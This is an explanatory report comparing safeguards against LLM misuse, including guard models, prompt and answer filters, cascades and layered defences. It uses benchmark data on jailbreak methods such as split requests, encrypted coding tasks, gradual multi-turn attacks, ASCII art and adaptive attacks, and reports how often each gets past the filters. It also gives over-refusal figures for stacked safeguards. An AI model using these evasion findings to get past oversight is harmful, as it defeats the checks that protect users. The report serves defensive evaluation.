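The 2025 study *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that general chatbots worked better as guards than specialised products did. By 2026 the best specialised guards had caught up on plainly worded content. The table shows some of the results from Waibl and colleagues, who used 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, and 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless answers. The last two columns are for prompts.

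| Guard | Type | Harmful prompts caught | Harmful answers caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion, strict) | Specialised | 94.9% | 95.8% | 0% | 0.19 |
| WildGuard | Specialised | 92.5% | 91.3% | 0.3% | 0.17 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Specialised | 70.4% | 82.3% | 2.0% | 0.29 |
| ShieldGemma (2 billion) | Specialised | 18.3% | 18.0% | 0% | 0.03 |
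| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 94.6% | 0.3% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 89.5% | 95.4% | 0.3% | 1.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General | 64.6% | 92.1% | 0% | 0.68 |

Performance varies much more among guards of the same type than between the best guards of each type, so whether a guard is specialised does little to predict how well it performs.

The cost comparison changed as the study grew. Waibl and colleagues covered 28 systems from 17 providers in the version they presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They found that specialised guards were five to ten times faster and about ten times cheaper than general models on undisguised content. In the later version, they lower the speed advantage to about five times and say that cost depends more on how an operator runs the guard than on its type.

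The specialised guard model Qwen3Guard cost 12.9 cents per 1,000 prompts on a rented processor when it handled them one at a time, and 0.4 cents when it handled them in batches. The general model gpt-oss-120b cost 6.4 cents through an API, so Qwen3Guard was about twice as expensive without batching and about a fifteenth of the price with it.

Even if a test on only 300 harmless prompts produces no false positives, the true false positive rate could be as high as 1.3%, according to Waibl and colleagues. At that rate, a service would wrongly block 13,000 of every million harmless requests.

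A general model's accuracy depends partly on how the operator words the question. Waibl and colleagues asked every model the same short question, whether the text was harmful. In a separate trial with longer instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 84.5%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 93.9% to 86.1%. The main results therefore understate how well Claude Sonnet can do as a guard.

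The way researchers build a test set can also favour some guards. An uncensored Mistral model wrote part of this one, and a small Mistral guard initially scored about 97%, well ahead of every other system. Waibl and colleagues suspected that the guard was responding to the writing style of a related model. After a different model paraphrased those prompts, the guard's score fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much.

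### Checking prompts or answers

Some general models were much better at judging answers than prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 64.6% of harmful prompts and 92.1% of harmful answers. The test may explain part of this gap, because the answers were explicit and came from a model without refusal training. The answers also excluded hate speech, one of the harder categories for prompts. The general model gpt-oss-120b judged prompts and answers about equally well, as did Qwen3Guard and WildGuard.

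In tests by Wang and colleagues, the two kinds of check stopped different attacks. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna, where the differences are clearest. One of the attacks, LLM-Fuzzer, varies handwritten jailbreaks until one works.

| Attack | No safeguard | WildGuard on prompts | WildGuard on answers | GuardReasoner on prompts | GuardReasoner on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Fuzzer | 82% | 1% | 41% | 4% | 48% |
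| Request split into pieces | 78% | 33% | 9% | 15% | 4% |
| Request in Bengali | 25% | 19% | 19% | 6% | 6% |

LLM-Fuzzer's prompts resemble known jailbreaks, so a guard can detect them before the model answers. A request split into pieces looks harmless until the model puts them together. A service that checks both the prompt and the answer would probably stop many attacks that a single check would miss.

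Answer checks also produced fewer false alarms. WildGuard blocked more than 10% of the OR-Bench prompts when it checked prompts and fewer than 5% when it checked answers. A borderline question often gets a plainly harmless answer. However, checking answers makes users wait longer.

Xin and colleagues also report prompt and answer checks separately. The next table shows some of their results with Mistral-7B as the main model. In each filter's column, the first figure is the share of attack prompts it flagged, and the second is the share of answers it flagged. OpenAI's moderation service is a free classifier, and o3 is a general reasoning model they used as a guard.

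| Attack | Success without a filter | OpenAI moderation | Llama Guard | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prompts (TAP) | 98% | 71%, 34% | 87%, 69% | 99%, 95% |
| Request split into pieces (DrAttack) | 67% | 70%, 35% | 58%, 31% | 98%, 83% |
| Request rewritten inside another task (ReNeLLM) | 85% | 34%, 59% | 85%, 87% | 71%, 95% |
| Request encrypted in a coding task (CodeChameleon) | 42% | 3%, 36% | 43%, 74% | 99%, 75% |

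The advantage of checking answers is clearest for the encrypted requests, where OpenAI's filter flagged only 3% of the prompts but 36% of the answers. However, the two figures are not directly comparable, because the second counts every answer, including refusals, so a filter that correctly leaves refusals unflagged gets a lower score.

### Can at least one filter catch every attack?

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one of their six filters can detect nearly every attack they tested, but their false alarm results make this less impressive. They paired each of their 417 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic (for example, instructions for making a bomb and a history of bomb technology). The table shows how the filters did on these requests without any jailbreak.

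| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% | 0.46 |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 |
| Prompt Guard (original version) | 100% | 100% | 0.22 |
| InjecGuard, a small classifier for prompt injection | 47% | 6% | 0.03 |
| GradSafe, which uses the internals of a model | 97% | 12% | 40.67 |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |

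The times come from a separate test on conversations and cover both the prompt and the answer. Xin and colleagues report the times in seconds in one place and milliseconds in another, but only seconds are plausible for o3.

Prompt Guard flagged nearly every attack, but it also flagged every harmless request, so its results don't show that it can tell the two apart. o3 distinguished them better. Whatever the attack and the main model, no more than 9% of attack prompts got past both its prompt check and its answer check. It flagged 14% of the harmless requests, but these were hard cases, so the rate on ordinary traffic would be lower. Using o3 cost about $9.60 per 1,000 checks.

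The conclusion also depends on hindsight, because an operator doesn't know which attack is coming and so can't pick the filter that will catch it. Running all six filters would catch more attacks, but the system would block a harmless request whenever any one of them raised a false alarm.

Xin and colleagues found that attacks on Llama models got past the filters more often than attacks on other models, and suggested that attacks that work on Llama are stealthier. A simpler explanation is that Llama models refuse more often, and an answer filter should let refusals through. On Llama 2, only 17% of the prompts from one attack produced harmful answers without any filter, but 57% passed both of OpenAI's checks.

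Some of this study's published figures can't be right. For one attack on GPT-4 Turbo, Llama Guard reportedly flagged 92% of the prompts, so at most 8% could have got past both the prompt check and the answer check, but the reported figure is 21%. Small differences between filters in this study are therefore weak evidence that one filter is better than another.

### The same filter with opposite results

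Wang et al. and Xin et al. both tested the original Prompt Guard and got nearly opposite results. Wang et al. found that it had a low false positive rate but let through 94% of persuasive prompts aimed at Llama 3. Xin et al. found that it caught at least 94% of such prompts on every model but also flagged every harmless request.

The results probably differ because the two teams read Prompt Guard's output differently. Prompt Guard gives separate scores for jailbreaks and prompt injections. Xin and colleagues added the two scores and blocked any input whose total was above 0.99. If the filter gives ordinary instructions a high injection score, this rule blocks almost everything. Wang and colleagues presumably used only the jailbreak score.

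Llama Guard also did much better in tests by Xin and colleagues, who seem to have used the third version, than in tests by Wang and colleagues, who used the original. A product name is therefore not enough to identify what a study tested.

### Harmless requests in disguise

Waibl and colleagues tested jailbreak detection separately, using four collections of attacks. Three of these also include harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, which the researchers say a guard should allow.

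| Guard | Type | Attacks caught | Disguised harmless requests flagged | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 |
| PIGuard | Specialised | 72.7% | 58.5% | 0.21 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86 million) | Specialised | about 52% | about 31% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 88.2% | 14.7% | 2.46 |
| GPT-5 mini | General | 81.5% | 7.6% | 0.95 |

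General models did much better here because they respond more to the request and less to the disguise. But the false positives matter less than they appear to in the table, because people seldom put a harmless question inside a jailbreak, and an operator might be happy to block those who do. Part of the test set is also narrow, since all 836 harmless prompts in one of its three collections are disguised versions of a single sentence.

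Newer and larger general models mostly raised fewer false alarms but were not much better at catching attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 77.7% of attacks and flagged 14.4% of the disguised harmless requests, compared with 76.6% and 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5.

When Claude was used as a guard, Anthropic's own classifiers sometimes stopped it before it could give a verdict, which is a complication for anyone who rents a model for this purpose. Waibl and colleagues counted each stop as a "harmful" verdict. Without those cases, Sonnet 4.6 flagged only 3.5% of the harmless requests.

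In BELLS-O, almost every guard failed on ASCII art, in which letters are drawn with keyboard characters. Half of the 19 systems caught less than about 12% of these attacks. BELLS-O tests guards without a main model, so it doesn't measure whether one would understand such a request well enough to answer it.

### Attacks over several messages

X-Teaming defeated guards that could see the model's answers as well as the prompts. Against Llama 3, it succeeded 95% of the time with either WildGuard or GuardReasoner. GradientCuff, which detects attacks using the main model's own tendency to refuse, gave the best defensive result, cutting the success rate on Llama 3 from 91% to 64%. On Vicuna, which refuses less, the rate with GradientCuff was still 93%.

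Xin and colleagues seem to report the opposite result. They concluded that filters effectively detect Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and gradually moves towards a harmful one. On GPT-4 Turbo, Llama Guard flagged 96% of the inputs and OpenAI's filter flagged 76%. But the same filters caught plain harmful requests at almost the same rates, 96% and 77%. The other four filters also had nearly equal rates for Crescendo and plain requests. The researchers may have given the filters the underlying request instead of the gradual conversation.

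Their results for answers are less encouraging. Crescendo succeeded on 32% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo, but Llama Guard flagged only 14% of the answers, so it missed more than half of the successful attacks. On GPT-4o, Crescendo succeeded on 43% of requests, and Llama Guard missed at least 74% of the successful attacks. o3 did better as a guard, flagging 29% of the answers from GPT-4 Turbo and 39% of those from GPT-4o.

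### Old models and fixed attacks

The newest of the main models in these comparisons is a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and most have 7 to 13 billion parameters. Current models refuse more attacks by themselves, which leaves less for a safeguard to add. They are also better at decoding disguised requests, which could make a weak filter more dangerous. These studies can't show which effect is larger.

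Most of the attacks were also fixed, meaning the researchers prepared them without the safeguard in place. Wang and colleagues ran TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming directly against the protected systems but prepared their other six attacks in advance. Waibl and colleagues used only fixed prompts, to test guards independently of any main model.

Xin and colleagues ran one small test of how much this matters, with TAP attacking Mistral-7B behind OpenAI's filter. TAP succeeded 28.4% of the time when it ignored the filter and 88.3% when it took the filter into account, compared with 97.6% with no filter. The researchers take this as evidence that filters make attacks take more effort. They do, but the average number of rounds rose only from 2.0 to 3.4, which would hardly deter anyone running an automated attack.

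*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 recently published defences.

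## When is each safeguard worth its cost?

A safeguard is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs the computing it uses, the time users spend waiting and the useful requests it blocks. For a month of traffic,

net benefit = P × H − C − D − F × V,

where P is the number of harmful answers the safeguard prevents, H is the harm from one of them, C is the added computing cost, D is the cost of the added delay, F is the number of harmless requests it wrongly blocks, and V is what one of those requests was worth. P and F leave out requests that the model would have refused anyway.

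H is the hardest figure to estimate. An operator can often avoid estimating it precisely by calculating the value above which the safeguard is worth its cost, then judging whether H is likely to exceed it.

### The added computing and delay

Let G be the cost of one full answer from the main model, and N the number of altered copies used in smoothing.

| Safeguard | Added computing per request |
|---|---|
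| Smoothing that returns an answer to an altered copy | (N − 1) × G |
| Smoothing that then answers the original prompt | N × G |
| Prompt filter | One check, minus G × the share of requests blocked |
| Output check | One check |
| Cascade | First check + share passed on × second check |

The smoothing formulas leave out the cost of the judge and of any rewriting of the copies. The saving in the prompt filter's formula is usually tiny. For example, blocking 1,000 of a million requests saves 0.1% of the main model's bill.

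The same guard model needs more computation as an output check than as a prompt filter because it has to read the answer too. For a 60-token prompt, a 300-token answer and a 70-billion-parameter main model, an 8-billion-parameter guard adds about 2% to the computation when it reads only the prompt and about 11% when it reads the whole exchange.

Wang and colleagues define added delay as response time with the safeguard minus response time without it. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) adds up the times for the prompt filter, the model and the output filter, plus network time if the filters run elsewhere. This sum overstates the wait if a filter runs at the same time as the model. The paper cites guard models that take between 4 and 1,430 milliseconds.

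### One month of traffic

Suppose a chat service gets a million requests a month, and the undefended model would give harmful answers to 100 of them. An answer costs 0.2 cents, a second of a user's time is worth 0.1 cents, and a wrongly blocked request costs 10 cents. All the prices and error rates in this example are invented.

- Smoothing uses ten copies, makes users wait five seconds and wrongly blocks 0.2% of requests.
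- The prompt filter costs 2% as much as an answer, takes 0.05 seconds and wrongly blocks 0.1%.
- The output check uses a large guard that costs half as much as an answer. It releases the answer sentence by sentence, which adds 0.3 seconds, and wrongly blocks 0.05%.
- The cascade has a small first check that costs 2% as much as an answer and sends 10% of exchanges to the same large guard. Its computing cost is therefore 2% + 10% × 50% = 7% of an answer. It also adds 0.3 seconds, and it wrongly blocks 0.03%.

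| Safeguard | Harmful answers prevented | Computing | Delay | Useful requests lost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 50 | $18,000 | $5,000 | $200 | $23,200 |
| Prompt filter | 60 | $40 | $50 | $100 | $190 |
| Output check | 90 | $1,000 | $300 | $50 | $1,350 |
| Cascade | 80 | $140 | $300 | $30 | $470 |

The cascade prevents fewer harmful answers than the output check because the large guard never sees the attacks that the first check misses.

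Smoothing costs the most and prevents the least, even though the table leaves out the cost of the worse answers that smoothing produces. It would prevent more if most attacks were gibberish suffixes, but a perplexity filter would catch most of those for a few dollars. Using two copies instead of ten cuts the computing cost to $2,000 but may not cut the total cost. At the 19% rate of wrongful refusals in the earlier two-copy example, lost requests would cost $19,000.

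The best choice depends on the harm from each missed attack. The next table shows the net benefit for four values of H.

| Harm per miss | Smoothing | Prompt filter | Cascade | Output check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | −$23,150 | −$130 | −$390 | −$1,260 | No safeguard |
| $10 | −$22,700 | $410 | $330 | −$450 | Prompt filter |
| $50 | −$20,700 | $2,810 | $3,530 | $3,150 | Cascade |
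| $1,000 | $26,800 | $59,810 | $79,530 | $88,650 | Output check |

A safeguard is worth its extra cost when that cost, divided by the number of additional harmful answers it prevents, is less than the harm done by one such answer. The prompt filter is worth using once each harmful answer does more than about $3 of harm. The cascade costs $280 more than the filter and prevents 20 more harmful answers, so it is the better choice above $14. The output check costs $880 more than the cascade and prevents ten more, so it is the best choice above $88.

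The value of a lost request can matter as much. If it is $5 instead of ten cents, as it might be on a service for professionals, the prompt filter's total cost rises to $5,090 and the cascade's to $1,940. The filter then costs more than the cascade and prevents less, so it is not the best choice at any value of H.

### Adding a second layer

An operator can also run several safeguards and block a request if any of them raises an alarm. For layers that miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that gets past both as

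p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. The misses simply multiply if ρ is 0. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and ρ is 0.5, 5.5% get past both, compared with 1% for unrelated misses.

Two independent layers with false positive rates f₁ and f₂ together block f₁ + f₂ − f₁ × f₂ of harmless requests, slightly less than the sum of the two rates. For example, two layers with rates of 0.1% block almost 0.2% of harmless requests. The total is lower if both layers tend to block the same harmless requests.

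In the worked example, adding the prompt filter to the output check costs about $190 more. If the two safeguards' misses are independent, the filter stops six of the ten harmful answers that would otherwise remain, at about $32 each. If the filter stops only one, the cost per harmful answer stopped is about $190.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap for checks on AI agents, using 560 dangerous actions such as deleting a production database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did, a correlation of about 0.43. Pairing one of those judges with text-matching rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and the judge.

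Using judges from different companies hardly helped. A DeepSeek model's misses overlapped with the Claude models' about as much as the Claude models' overlapped with one another. Extra rules didn't necessarily help either. One additional set cut the rules' own misses by 20%, but a group of three judges would have caught all the newly caught actions anyway.

Yang did not test attackers who adapt, and someone who knew the rules could word an action to avoid them. The rules also missed 53% of dangerous actions in a test set on subjects they didn't cover, such as cloud computing. One judge sent 47 of the 560 actions to a human reviewer. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those count as caught and 9.8% if they don't, so the higher figure applies to an operator with no reviewers.

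Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven layers of defense around Vicuna-7B against an attacker who adapted. The layers included an 8-billion-parameter guard model, a perplexity filter and a small version of SmoothLLM. The guard model alone cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. Adding the other six layers cut it to 2.3%, a further drop that could easily be chance. Adding them also raised the refusal rate for harmless prompts on sensitive topics from 26% to 83%.

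The separate layers' refusals would have covered only 60% of those prompts. The full system also refused 23 of the 100 prompts that no layer refused when used alone. Some layers change the instructions or the prompt, so together they can cause refusals that none of them causes alone. Testing each layer separately can miss these refusals, so an operator has to test the assembled system.

The combined layers also gave less protection than the separate tests suggested. Without the guard model, 57% of attacks got past the other six layers, compared with the 47% implied by the results for individual layers. None of the four pairs of safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked did better than its stronger member alone. The guard model's 3% attack success rate rose to 19% when another language model rewrote the prompts.

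### Eight methods that need no training

Other safeguards are meant to make the model itself behave more safely without retraining it. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of them on four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Four add safety instructions, examples or a step in which the model considers the request. Two adjust the model's internal activity, and two change how it chooses each token.

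The table shows some results for Mistral-7B. ROSE compares the model's predictions under good and bad instructions, then avoids tokens that the bad instructions make more likely.

| Method | GCG attack success | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU score | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 9% | 55.6% | 8.9 |
| Llama 2's standard safety instructions | 10% | 23% | 52.1% | 8.2 |
| Goal prioritisation (instructions with examples) | 1% | 38% | 32.8% | 9.3 |
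| Steering towards refusal | 39% | 19% | 55.6% | 8.4 |
| ROSE | 18% | 12% | 52.4% | 18.7 |

ROSE gives good protection with few extra refusals, but it doubles generation time because it calculates two predictions for every token. Goal prioritisation stops more attacks, but it lowers the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, most of the way to the 25% expected from guessing.

Some of the refusal figures are doubtful because Si and colleagues used a keyword judge. According to this judge, SAGE, which makes the model assess a request's safety before answering, refused 100% of harmless prompts on Mistral-7B. Yet SAGE scored 9.1 out of 10 on a separate test of answer quality, compared with 8.2 for the undefended model. The judge's list of refusal phrases includes "harmful" and "illegal", so it probably counted many safety assessments as refusals.

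The same study also tested eight combinations on Llama 2-7B, each with one method from each group. None improved safety, truthfulness and bias together without side effects. The combination rated best overall lowered the GCG attack's success rate from 39.5% to 25%, but it raised refusals of harmless prompts from 40% to 83%, which few operators would accept. Adding safeguards can also make a system less safe. Another combination raised the AutoDAN attack's success rate from 1% to 71% and lowered answer quality from 7.0 to 1.0 out of 10.

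### What retries do to a low miss rate

Attackers can retry, so a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about 63% over 100 independent attempts. A better safeguard that cuts the chance per attempt to 0.1% lowers this to about 10%, but over 1,000 attempts the chance is again about 63%.

Nguyen and colleagues caution that the retry formula may not hold when attackers adapt or requests differ in difficulty. An attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed sooner than the formula predicts. But if the 1% success rate is an average in which one request in 100 always works and the others never do, repeating the same request gains nothing.

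Closing accounts after repeated alarms can protect a service more than improving its filter. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 90% chance of raising an alarm, and the service closes an account after three alarms. An attacker with one account then has only about a 3% chance of succeeding, but with 30 accounts the chance rises to about 63%. How well the limit works therefore depends on the checks that make new accounts hard to open.

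The same rule would also close some honest users' accounts. With a 0.1% false positive rate, about 8% of people who send 1,000 harmless requests would trigger at least three alarms. A service could avoid most of these closures by counting only recent alarms or having someone review each account before closing it.

Tracking users across requests also takes computing power. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, which looks for people trying to extract an operator's hidden instructions over several queries. It took 33 milliseconds per query on average and handled 21.9 queries a second, compared with 35 to 39 for simpler checks. It would therefore need about 60–80% more hardware than those checks to handle the same traffic.

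### Tuning 48 guardrail settings

Operators usually choose a filter's threshold and wording by hand. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) searched for the best settings automatically. Abdulkadir tested Mistral-7B with every combination of four optional safety instructions and three filter settings (off, or blocking when a classifier's harm score reached 0.5 or 0.8). Each of the 48 combinations received 50 requests for malware, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts.

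With no safeguards, malware requests succeeded 48% of the time and jailbreaks 98%. Across all 48 settings, malware success ranged from 38% to 60%, and jailbreak success never fell below 88%. The filter added about 0.1 seconds to answers that took seven to nine seconds. With 50 prompts per test, a rate of 48% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so chance could explain many of the differences.

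The scoring has a more serious flaw, which Abdulkadir partly acknowledges. The same classifier determined which answers were blocked and which final answers counted as harmful, and its input included the prompt as well as the answer. At the 0.5 setting, the filter replaced every flagged answer with a stock refusal. If 0.5 was also the threshold for scoring, the roughly 90% of jailbreaks still counted as successes must have ended in stock refusals that the classifier flagged because of the prompts.

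The figures for harmless prompts are misleading for the same reason. Without a filter, the classifier flagged 42% of the exchanges, so a filter at 0.5 would have blocked about the same share. But after filtering, the score fell to 22%, which looks like an improvement.

Optuna, an automatic search tool, found similar settings in about an eighth of the time by trying 24 combinations on ten prompts per test. It minimised a score that weighted each kind of attack at 0.4, and false alarms and delay at 0.1 each. Taken at face value, these weights make one percentage point of attack success equal to four points of false alarms. For a service with 100 attacks among a million requests, that would mean about 40,000 wrongful blocks to prevent one harmful answer. Automatic tuning can save time, but an operator should replace such weights with the costs and traffic in the net-benefit formula.

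### A general chat service

Most misses on a general chat service do little harm, and nearly all its users are harmless, so false alarms and delay usually matter most. At the prices in the worked example, a prompt filter is the best choice if a typical miss does $3 to $14 of harm, and a cascade is best if it does $14 to $88.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, recommend a perplexity filter as the default for such services. They compared 11 defences on six open models, and this filter was cheap to run and hardly affected scores on mathematics and knowledge tests. But their results are a strong argument against it. The system refused 43–45% of ordinary user questions with the filter, compared with less than 3% without it. On Llama 3.1 8B, the filter reduced the share of plainly harmful questions that were answered by only half a percentage point, from 7.5% to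 7.0%. At ten cents per lost request, the extra refusals would cost about $40,000 per million requests.

In the same study, Llama Guard left refusals of ordinary questions almost unchanged but cut Llama 3.1's score on health questions from 53% to 15%. SmoothLLM raised Llama 3.1's delay and energy use by more than 400%.

Before choosing a safeguard, the operator should run each candidate on its own traffic without blocking anything and count the harmless requests it flags, overall and by subject. If a filter flags none of 10,000 harmless requests, the operator can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below about 0.03%. The operator should also measure how long users wait for the first word and how many attacks succeed against the model without any added safeguard.

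### A model with dangerous specialist knowledge

A small chance of a disaster can make H very large. If a harmful answer has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to $10 billion of damage, its expected harm is $10,000. At that figure, the output check in the worked example is worth about $99,000 a month more than the cascade.

Even smoothing could then be worth its cost as an extra layer if it prevented at least three more harmful answers a month. An operator could also use a cascade, in which a first check sends only requests on dangerous subjects to smoothing. If these were 1% of requests, the nine extra answers for each would cost about $180 a month, instead of $18,000 for smoothing every request. The cascade would not protect against attacks that hide their subject from the first check.

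The success rate of a single attempt is a poor measure here, because one patient attacker may be enough. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose measuring the time it takes to get past the safeguards:

1. Experts write a set of requests that represents what someone would need to cause serious harm.
2. Skilled testers try to get answers to them, and the developer records how many they obtain for the time they spend.
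3. Testers keep their accounts when they would have been banned, but the developer adds time to their record. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past identity checks.
4. The developer combines these times with estimates of how long an amateur would keep trying and how likely they would be to succeed.
5. The developer compares the resulting risk with the risk if the AI system did not exist.

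If getting past the safeguards takes an attacker longer than the AI saves, the attacker has little reason to use the AI. The fourth step is the weak point, because it relies on experts' guesses about people who have rarely been observed. But this method includes the benefits of bans, identity checks and quick repairs, which an attack success rate leaves out.

Clymer and colleagues also have the developer keep testing after release and forecast the risk a month ahead, which leaves time to fix a weakness before the risk becomes too high. A company in this position should measure how quickly it can fix weaknesses and how many legitimate specialists its safeguards block.

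### A small operator using another company's model

A small business that rents a model can't use probes on it. The provider also has its own safeguards, so P should cover only the harmful answers that get past them.

Fixed costs matter more when there are few requests. Suppose the business handles 10,000 requests a month and pays $20 for the answers. At the rate in the worked example, it would give one harmful answer a month, and the prompt filter would prevent 0.6 a month on average. If the filter needs a graphics processor rented at $1 an hour, or about $730 a month, it is worth its cost only if each harmful answer it prevents would have done more than about $1,200 of harm.

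A small classifier avoids most of that expense. The guard in *AgentRedBench* (2026) has 142 million parameters and takes about 39 milliseconds on one CPU core. Guard models with 7 to 8 billion parameters take 25 to 50 milliseconds but need a GPU. However, the small guard looks for instructions planted in text that an agent's tools return, so it may not detect jailbreaks well.

Safety instructions cost even less to run. Si and colleagues found that the standard Llama 2 instructions raised Llama 3.1 70B's refusals of plainly harmful requests from 88% to 97.5% and of harmless ones from 0% to 3%. The instructions also lowered the model's MMLU score from 63.8% to 55.7%, so the operator should check the effect on its own tasks.

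The operator should first test the rented model as it is, with real customer requests and with attacks relevant to the business. Only the attacks that succeed are useful for choosing an extra filter. The operator should repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model or its safeguards. Because traffic is low, a filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly block about ten requests a month, few enough for someone to read them all.
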